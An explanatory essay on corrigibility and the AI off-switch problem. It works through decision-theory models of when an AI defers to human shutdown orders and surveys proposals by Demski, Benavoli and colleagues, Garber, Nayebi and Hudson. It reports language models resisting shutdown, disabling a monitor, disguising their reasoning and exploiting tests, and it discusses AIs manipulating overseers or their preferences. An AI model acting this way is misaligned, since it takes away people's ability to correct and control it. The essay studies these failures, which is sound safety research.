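In Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory, a traveller has a doubt that reasoning can't remove. She must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told her that she will die in whichever city she chooses. If she leans towards Aleppo, that is evidence that Death is waiting there, so Damascus looks safer. But if she then leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer for the same reason.

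An AI in a similar position would take an order to stop as evidence that whatever it concludes about its goal will be wrong, even after it has accounted for the order. Shutting down would be the only way to avoid acting on a wrong conclusion. Ordinary updating cannot represent this belief, because the AI treats the order like any other evidence and, once it has worked out a new average, has no separate belief that this average is mistaken.

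The traveller's doubt lasts because Death's prediction depends on what she decides. A fault in an AI's method usually doesn't depend on the AI's decisions, because the programmers made the mistake earlier and it stays the same while the AI looks for it. Decision theories also disagree about what the traveller should do, and it isn't clear that any of their answers would help an AI accept correction.

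A comment on the Arbital article suggests giving a high prior probability to goals with a small target and a penalty of a billion for missing it. The AI would then expect almost any action, including taking its programmers apart, to be a disaster. The comment adds that the AI would be limited to very small steps until it was surer of the target. It could still learn by harmless observation, though, so its caution would last only until it had finished learning.

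Arbital sees some hope that corrigibility has a simple core, which would be the same even if aliens were building the AI. One way to teach this core might be to have the AI imagine that it is building a lesser AI and could make mistakes, then ask how it would want that AI to behave. The result would be difficult to test, because an AI that seemed corrigible below the human level might draw extreme conclusions from the same principle once it was more intelligent. The article therefore treats the principle as a second line of defence, alongside specific measures such as a suspend button.

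### Doubt at every level

The AI in the table is uncertain about its method but assumes that people stop a faulty AI 80% of the time. It could also be uncertain about that figure, and then about its way of revising the figure. In *Learning Normativity*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes an AI that learns at all these levels at once. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, says its target differs significantly from both value learning and imitation.

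Demski models value learning on how children learn a language. They hear many mistakes, nobody can give them a complete list of rules, and native speakers sometimes disagree about what is correct. Children still learn to tell correct usage from errors, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. An AI that learned values this way would not treat anything people told it as final. It would also learn how to interpret what people say, and they could correct both its interpretations and how it learns to interpret.

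Demski's sketch of such a learner uses quantilizers, which pick a plan at random from, say, the best 1% of a pool instead of taking the single best. This limits the damage if the scores are wrong. A quantilizer needs a way to score plans, a pool in which catastrophic plans are rare, and a percentage. In the sketch, a second quantilizer chooses all three for the first, a third chooses them for the second, and so on until an extra level no longer changes the result. People can give feedback at any level, and the AI then revises its beliefs about where the process should have started.

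Demski acknowledges that the sketch falls short in two ways. First, it converts each piece of feedback into a change of belief by a fixed rule that the AI never doubts, so learning to interpret people better doesn't change how their feedback affects its beliefs. Second, a harmful candidate at the start could choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs, then disappear from the process before anyone could correct it.

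Doubt at every level can also cancel itself out. Suppose the AI with a 10% doubt about its method is unsure how to handle risk. Under one rule, the value of acting is the average, 6. Under a more cautious rule, it is the midpoint between the average and the worst case of −30, which is −12. The AI thinks each rule is equally likely to be right. It is just as unsure how to handle this disagreement, so it applies the same two rules to 6 and −12, and then to the results.

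| Level | Average rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −12 |
| 2 | −3 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −5.25 | −6.375 |
| 4 | −5.81 | −6.09 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both figures approach −6. By the same calculation, waiting for people comes to −5, so the AI switches itself off without asking them. Although it doubted its rules at every level, it still has one definite number for each option, as a machine with a single settled rule would. The same happens with any finite set of continuous rules, applied at every level, if each rule's result always falls strictly between the highest and lowest figures it is given.

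A rule that always takes the worst case behaves differently, because it ignores every value except the lowest. Even if the AI gave that rule a probability of only 1% at each level and the average rule 99%, the value of acting would fall all the way to −30.

Demski's proposal would therefore keep an AI deferential only if people's feedback kept giving it new information. That is doubtful at the higher levels, where people often overlook considerations that would be obvious to them in a concrete case. A capable AI might come to think that it understood how to interpret people better than they could explain it. Under the principle that nothing is ever 100% certain, the AI would still assign some probability to being wrong, but as with Cromwell's rule, that probability might be far too small to make it wait for a fallible human.

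One suggestion in discussion of the proposal is that an AI could treat its own source code as a message from its designers, who chose the code because they expected it to lead to a good estimate of human values. It could then recognise a bug as something they didn't mean. This might catch a sign error like the one in Carey's example, as long as the bug hadn't damaged the part of the AI that interprets messages. Demski objects that the designers would have to build in a particular model of how people communicate, and the AI could never get beyond it.

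### Values that keep changing

People's wishes change, so an AI that follows them always has something left to learn. The AI can resolve its uncertainty about those wishes, but each change creates more. People are a good source of information about these changes, since they usually notice when they have changed their minds.

Suppose the value a person places on some action shifts at each step by a random amount with variance q. The AI then hears one remark, which equals the current value plus an error with variance r. If its posterior variance was v after the previous remark, it has grown to v + q by the time of the next. Precisions add, as they did for fixed values, so the variance settles where

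1/v = 1/(v + q) + 1/r

Multiplying out gives v² + qv = qr, and the positive solution is

v = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

Engineers use the same calculation, the Kalman filter, to track moving objects. With q = 0.01 and r = 1, the variance settles at about 0.095 and never falls below that, however many remarks the AI hears. If the remarks are more accurate, with r = 0.01, the variance settles at about 0.006.

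In the running example, remarks have an error variance of 16, and the AI waits for the human only while its own variance is above 2. Drift alone would hold the variance at 2 if q were about 0.29. Her valuation would then typically move by about 0.53 between remarks, which is a large change for an action worth 1 on the AI's average estimate.

Such an AI would also stay open to correction. Each new remark would move its estimate an eighth of the way towards what she said, whereas the coarsened learner, which discounts its evidence to keep its posterior wide, had almost stopped responding after 1,000 remarks. The AI would give old evidence less weight because that evidence is out of date.

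But the floor depends on how often the AI hears her remarks and how precise they are. If it hears them 100 times as often, her values drift only a hundredth as much between remarks, and its variance settles at about 0.21. The AI then bypasses her, although her values are changing as fast as before. When drift is slow, the floor is roughly √(qr), so making each remark 100 times as precise also lowers it about tenfold. A highly capable AI would presumably get information about her values both more often and more precisely.

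A designer could make the AI believe that values drift faster than they do. The AI could check this belief against records of how people's wishes have changed. If the designer prevented that check, the AI's inflated uncertainty would cause the usual problems for people.

Drift makes the AI more uncertain about her future values than her present ones, because the variance of its forecast grows by q with each step ahead. With q and r both at 0.01, the variance is 0.006 for her present values and 0.106 for her values ten steps later. This is a good reason to avoid irreversible plans and to ask her again later, but a weaker reason to obey her veto today, because she can't foresee how her values will drift either.

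The formula also assumes that the AI's actions don't affect drift. Neth warns that an AI might have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and that it could do this even if it accepts being switched off. An AI that influenced people towards stable, predictable wishes would also lower q, which would reduce the uncertainty that was supposed to keep it deferential.

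### Options that people can't rank

Sometimes a person has no settled preference for the AI to learn. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon studied this case in two papers in 2025. In one example, a worker at an online shop has to consider both the shop's money and its returns policy when deciding whether to refund a customer. When the two conflict, she may be unable to rank the options.

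Benavoli and colleagues suppose that someone makes her choose anyway. She weighs the two considerations against each other, but the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose a refund is better by 3 on policy and worse by 2 on money. With equal weights it is better by 0.5 overall. If the weight on policy varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1, the overall difference varies with a standard deviation of

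0.1 × |3 − (−2)| = 0.5

She then chooses the refund about 84% of the time and refuses it the other 16%. If a refund were instead better by 0.6 on policy and 0.4 on money, it would also be better by 0.5 overall, and she would always choose it. She is perfectly rational in both cases, but an AI that assumes a single scale of value would mistake the refusals for error.

An AI with no uncertainty never finds it best to defer to a person who seems to make errors, so forcing a person to choose between options she finds incomparable can lead the AI to stop deferring to her. Developers who collect human comparisons to train language models generally don't let people answer that two responses are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that this procedure is flawed from the start.

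The original theorem largely holds again if the human can leave options unranked. If she is rational, no alternative dominates deferring to her, whether or not the AI is uncertain. This is weaker than proving that the AI should defer. When one option is better than another by one of her standards but worse by a different one, the AI cannot rank them either, and Benavoli and colleagues have it take no action.

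Unranked options don't remove the need for uncertainty, because if the person also makes real mistakes, an AI with no uncertainty still has a better option than deferring. The three researchers expect an AI to defer more often when it has to learn several scales of value, because that is harder than learning one, but more evidence would reduce this extra uncertainty like any other. In one of their simulations, an AI recovered both of a person's scales from 100 choices, except for differences that don't affect her choices.

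*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* considers a person who has one scale of value but can't tell close options apart, and who is free to say so. If the AI has no uncertainty, deferring to her is dominated only when the options are too close for her to distinguish. The AI therefore has reason to bypass her only when little is at stake.

The AI's own beliefs could be imprecise too. Instead of giving a hypothesis a probability of 30%, it might assign only a range, such as 20% to 40%. Neth points out that agents with imprecise probabilities sometimes refuse free information, so using imprecision to keep the AI humble would remove its reason to consult people. Benavoli and colleagues reply that the AI can hold precise probabilities about a person whose preferences are incomplete, so that evidence still narrows its beliefs about that incompleteness.

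### An order that outranks the task

The same three researchers also propose making the AI put shutdown orders above everything else it cares about. They want to solve an older problem, which Thornley (2024) described in *The shutdown problem*. Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to keep their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give up something they value to do so.

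Benavoli and colleagues want an AI that never blocks a shutdown people have ordered and never causes one they haven't. They also want its preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about the task. Independence implies that the value of an outcome is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. They prove that the AI can meet the first two requirements for every task only if the shutdown term depends on what people have ordered. In effect, the AI gets a bonus for complying that must exceed any gain from the task.

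No finite bonus for complying with a shutdown is safe if there is no limit to how many tasks the AI can finish. A bonus of 11 is enough when a single task is worth between 0 and 10. But if blocking the shutdown lets the AI finish three tasks, it could gain up to 30, which is more than the bonus. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every plan that complied would be infinitely valuable and the AI couldn't choose between them.

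Their solution is a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetizing. The AI first compares plans by whether they comply with the order and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of task value can make up for disobedience. They recommend that designers build in compliance as the top level and have the AI learn only the value of tasks. An AI that learned both from examples of people's preferences might pick up a general liking or dislike for shutdown, depending on which was more common in the data.

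The AI in this design defers because of the ranking, so it would shut down when ordered even if it were certain about every human preference or had settled on the wrong ones. Uncertainty matters only at the lower level, where the AI decides whether to consult people about the task. The proposal therefore avoids the dilemma about permanent doubt, but it gives up the idea that the AI stops because it might be mistaken.

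It also gives up any protection against mistaken orders. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people err about tasks but not about shutdown, which they consider simple enough for anyone to understand. On that assumption, a self-driving car would obey a toddler who pressed its off switch. They reply to such worries that the system's surroundings must make shutdown safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over from a disengaged autopilot.

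Absolute priorities are hard to combine with uncertainty about outcomes. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an AI that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. A shutdown order is clearer, but a similar problem could arise if the AI was ever unsure it could comply. Even a one-in-a-billion improvement in its chance of complying would outrank every other task, so it might do nothing but guard its shutdown button.

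The model also takes the order to stop or continue as given. Complying with either order ranks equally at the top level, so performance on the task breaks the tie. If a shutdown would leave the task unfinished, the AI has a reason to keep people from ordering one. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an AI might accept a worse result now to manipulate the button later. They also leave open how to implement the ranking. Current language models don't reliably follow one. Schlatter and colleagues found that most of the models they tested resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence, than when it was in the user's prompt.

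A different proposal leaves some of the AI's own options unranked. *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* describes agents with no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. They would follow a principle called Timestep Dominance, which compares plans separately for each possible time of shutdown. Suppose an AI could pay one coin to delay its shutdown. For any given time of shutdown, paying would leave it one coin poorer, so it has no reason to pay. This reasoning doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about human values, and the AI would treat a shutdown order only as the end of its work, not as evidence about its goal.

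## Does deference last when the AI knows more than its overseers?

With a bell-curve belief about an action's value, a value learner in the off-switch game waits for its overseer only while

σ² > 2|μ|β

As an AI becomes more capable, its uncertainty (σ), its best estimate of the action's value (μ) and the overseer's noise level (β) tend to change in ways that give it less reason to wait for the overseer.

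Suppose an AI has σ = 2 and μ = 1. It waits for any overseer whose noise level is below 2. An overseer just under that limit would wrongly stop an action worth 1 nearly 38% of the time. A more capable AI gets more out of the same evidence and finds better plans, so its σ might fall to 1 and its μ might rise to 3. It then waits only for an overseer whose noise level is below one sixth. An overseer just under that limit would wrongly stop an action worth 1 only about 0.25% of the time. An overseer who was good enough for the weaker AI may therefore be too noisy for the stronger one, even if her judgement hasn't changed. Her judgement may also get worse, because a more capable AI proposes plans that are harder to assess.

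A capable AI has many sources of information besides the overseer's veto. The formula also assumes that, apart from random mistakes, she knows what the action is worth. This assumption is least plausible when the AI has more sensors than she does and reads faster.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that the human sees everything. The human and the AI each observe part of the situation before they play the off-switch game. Both want the same outcome, the AI can ask the human without this itself lowering the payoff, and the human makes the best choice her information allows. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

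In the main example, a woman asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI writes either legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the AI knows which it wrote. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

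| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and lets it run on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and asks her first only when it has written modern code. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she allows it on 2.0 and stops it on 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.75, the highest they can achieve. The gain comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would otherwise stop because she couldn't tell it from code that would crash her computer. She is therefore better off on average when the AI runs legacy code without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI shares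 her interests.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait for the human's decision without lowering the payoff if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. They also prove that it never needs to wait if it already knows everything relevant that the human knows. In the original off-switch game, the human's private knowledge is her own preferences, so an AI that learns them completely no longer needs to wait for her decision.

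Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, even though it seems a natural way to close the gap. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to wait with both types, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI does best to run type A without asking and wait only with type B. She then knows that any request concerns type B, which she should stop only if the version is 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the AI still waited with both types.

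Communication has similarly mixed effects. In the original file example, the AI could tell her which code it wrote. She would then run only compatible code, for an expected payoff of 2, and the AI could always wait. But this works in general only if the AI can convey everything it has observed. If it can send only a few messages, allowing it one more can make it wait less often, because the extra message gives the two of them new ways to divide the decisions, and the best of these may leave more to the AI. Communication with a highly capable AI will realistically be limited, because people can't absorb everything it knows.

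The results about information also hold for a human who ignores what the AI's request implies and decides only from what she sees. With such a human, extra information can even lower the payoff, so an AI serving her could have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples.

In a more recent model, an AI knows its action is harmful and still doesn't ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket will fail. By the operator's standards, the grab is worth −840 if the bracket fails and +430 if it holds. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance it will fail, so the grab's expected value to her is +49 and she would approve it. The robot expects her to say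 yes, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so it goes ahead without asking and brings down the stack.

The robot is unsure of her values throughout but still doesn't ask, because her answer wouldn't reflect what the robot knows. If both understood a question to mean that the robot had found a hazard, she would stop the grab, and the expected payoff would be 96 higher than if the robot never asked. Over repeated rounds, she could start to intervene more readily by seeing what goes wrong or learning what the robot's questions mean. The failure happens partly because Tong's robot can't describe the bracket or call off the grab itself.

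### Repeated decisions, mistakes and the cost of asking

The original game also lasts one round, and its strongest result requires a human who makes no mistakes and whom the AI can consult without penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes these assumptions one at a time.

They first let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The AI proposes the bad action, and the human orders it to shut down. The AI learns that this action isn't worth taking, but the other might be in the remaining 99 rounds. If it thinks the other action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 each time, staying on to propose it is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. The AI therefore ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of that round and proposes the other action in the next one.

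Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting her answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". A rational human would say "wait" if any other action were worth trying, so "shut down" means that nothing the AI could do is worth doing, and the AI has no reason to stay on. But the fix relies even more on her judgement, because she has to consider everything the AI might do later.

People find long plans hard to judge, so they are likely to make more mistakes as plans get longer. In Freedman and Gleave's example, a human shuts the AI down 10% of the time even when its plan is good. If the AI had 100 equally good actions to take and asked before each one, it would complete only about nine on average before being shut down. An AI that expects this has a strong reason to act without asking.

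Dividing a plan into small, simple steps makes each one easier to judge but requires more questions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless. In the earlier table, an AI with σ = 0.5 gained only 0.004 by waiting for a flawless human, so even a tiny penalty per question would stop it from asking. Freedman and Gleave conclude that the best strategy will sometimes be to act without asking, although an AI following it might still shut down when told to.

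They find these AIs' failures somewhat reassuring, because most of the AIs pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They suggest studying how much safety this near-deference provides.

A commenter on the post argued that human error matters less than the AI having a wrong model of that error. If the AI knows exactly how people err, and its prior includes their true values, things are "still mostly fine". The commenter also doubted that judging small steps is safe, since nobody could tell what a program was doing by approving each bit it sent over the internet. Another objection was that uncertainty about values lets people correct the AI's beliefs about its goal, but not the way it forms those beliefs. The commenter suspected that Bayesian uncertainty about values might even be counterproductive in the long run.

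### Several AIs at once

An AI's willingness to wait can also depend on what other AIs do. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give the example of two countries whose AIs detect a threat to undersea cables. Each AI can act at once, wait for its own government or switch itself off. The table shows the payoff to one of them.

| | Other AI acts | Other AI waits | Other AI switches off |
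|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each AI would wait if it were alone, because waiting would give it 5 and acting would give it 4. If both wait, each gets 6, and neither would gain by changing its choice alone. But if each expects the other to act, both act and get 3 each, and again neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Provided the other AI doesn't switch itself off, an AI should wait only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait too. Its uncertainty about what its own government wants doesn't affect this calculation.

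The two countries are rivals, but deference can also break down among AIs that share a goal. Agrawal and colleagues analyse AIs that all try to serve the same human. If two actions together are worth the sum of their separate values, AIs that would each defer alone also defer together, however many there are. A small departure from this sum can change the result. With σ = 1 and β = 1, an AI waits if it expects its action to be worth up to 0.5, so an AI that expects 0.4 would wait if it were alone. But if another AI is about to act, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the first AI expects its own action to add 0.55, so it acts without asking.

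A designer might try to prevent this by choosing what the AIs believe. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) made AIs defer in some special cases by giving them particular beliefs about which game they were playing and how rational the human was. A capable AI would probably test such beliefs against what it observed. Agrawal and colleagues keep beliefs fixed and leave open whether AIs that learned or communicated would coordinate on waiting or on bypassing people.

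### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Giving an AI a good goal may not be enough to keep it under human control. *The Veto Variable* points out that an AI that sees no value in being corrected has a reason to avoid being overridden, even if its goal is human welfare. Wiping out humanity would defeat that goal, but the AI might manipulate the few people who can override it. If it adds up everyone's welfare, harm to those few barely affects the total.

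This argument weakens if the goal includes people's control over their own future as part of their welfare, because manipulating the overseers then harms everyone. *The Veto Variable* analyses the problem but doesn't offer an AI design. Two other proposals try to make an AI accept human control even if it is certain of its goal.

**Ranking deference above the task.** Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate objectives, in order of priority:

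1. wait for human approval;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The AI adds up its scores on these objectives, giving more weight to those higher in the list. It scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. Because the value of the task has a fixed limit, the designer can weight waiting heavily enough that no score on the lower objectives could make up for acting alone. Benavoli and colleagues found that a finite bonus for compliance fails when there is no limit on what the AI can gain from its tasks.

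Nayebi proves that for a single decision, this AI always waits, whatever each side knows and however unreliable the human is. This avoids the odd effects of information that Garber and colleagues found, but it can reduce the payoff. In the first file example, an AI that always waits and says nothing earns 1 instead of 1.75. It could earn 2 by telling the woman which code it wrote. The rule about truth doesn't require it to tell her, because silence counts as truthful, but the task objective gives it a reason to.

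If the AI learns its objectives imperfectly, the bound on the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to AIs that create other AIs, but only under very demanding conditions. Let γ be the weight the AI gives to the next step relative to the present one. The theorem requires a safety margin greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights on the first four objectives, and this margin can't exceed the weight on the fourth. Each of the four weights is at least as large as the fourth, so γ has to be below 1/9, which excludes an AI that plans far ahead.

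Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an AI can satisfy the standard conditions for accepting correction and still do harm. To show that people benefit, he assumes they will stop the AI whenever their information suggests that its action would be worse than shutting it down. An overseer who knows much less than the AI may lack that information. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI, such as one that attackers have modified, will ever violate the conditions, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

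An AI that always waits uses a lot of human attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses when to use human oversight if there isn't enough for every decision. It also doesn't use uncertainty about preferences.

**Changing what the AI is rewarded for.** Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, alters an existing goal so that the AI accepts changes to it, including shutdown. In his example, an AI is heading for a target and has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct route disables these requests. Hudson changes the goal in three steps:

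1. Let the AI refuse any request at no cost. It then has no reason to go out of its way to press the button.
2. Have the AI predict the total reward it would earn from each action if it refused every request.
3. Give it that amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The AI cares only about this immediate reward.

The table illustrates this with a bonus of 0.1.

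| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept requests | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

With the new goal, the AI's best plan is to go straight to the target and shut down if asked. Hudson proves that the change doesn't reduce performance before a request arrives, and that no other goal that accepts changes does better when judged by the original goal. The method works for nearly any goal that doesn't include its own preservation. It assumes that designers specify the channels through which people can send requests, that the AI's other ways of blocking requests leave it at least slightly worse off, and that the AI's choice of goal doesn't otherwise change how the world responds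 to its actions.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models. They had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the altered goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests 92% of the time, and their behaviour on the task was no better than before. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on the altered goal would do.

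An AI with Hudson's goal doesn't have to ask anyone before it acts, so it could do serious damage before people respond. It also accepts changes from whoever controls the approved channels, including people who want to misuse it.

Neither proposal relies on uncertainty about human values. Even if an AI knew every human preference exactly, or had settled on the wrong ones, Nayebi's objectives would still make it wait and Hudson's would make it accept an update. Both designs depend on training to give the AI the intended objectives. A designer could still have the AI learn what people want from its task, as in Benavoli and colleagues' proposal.

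### When less deference serves people better

If an AI's model of people is right, extra deference can make them worse off. The woman with the files would lose 0.75 on average if her AI always waited without telling her about the code. Gleave writes in the comments on his post with Freedman that he wouldn't want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action. He would prefer one that asks only when it is unsure, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. In his view, assistance games focus on doing what people want, and strict corrigibility on avoiding harm even when the AI's model is wrong. He thinks practical systems need some of both, but knows of no good theory that combines them.

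Temporary deference can also be valuable. In the earlier table, an AI with σ = 2 gained 0.21 by waiting for a noisy human. Over 100 such decisions, people gain about 21 if the AI's beliefs are sound, and they keep that gain even if the AI later becomes confident and stops asking. They can also look for faults in the AI's model while their objections still change what it does.

That opportunity may be shorter than it looks if a capable AI has a reason from the start to resist shutdown, as Arbital argues. People can rely on the early period most safely if they can shut the AI down without its cooperation.
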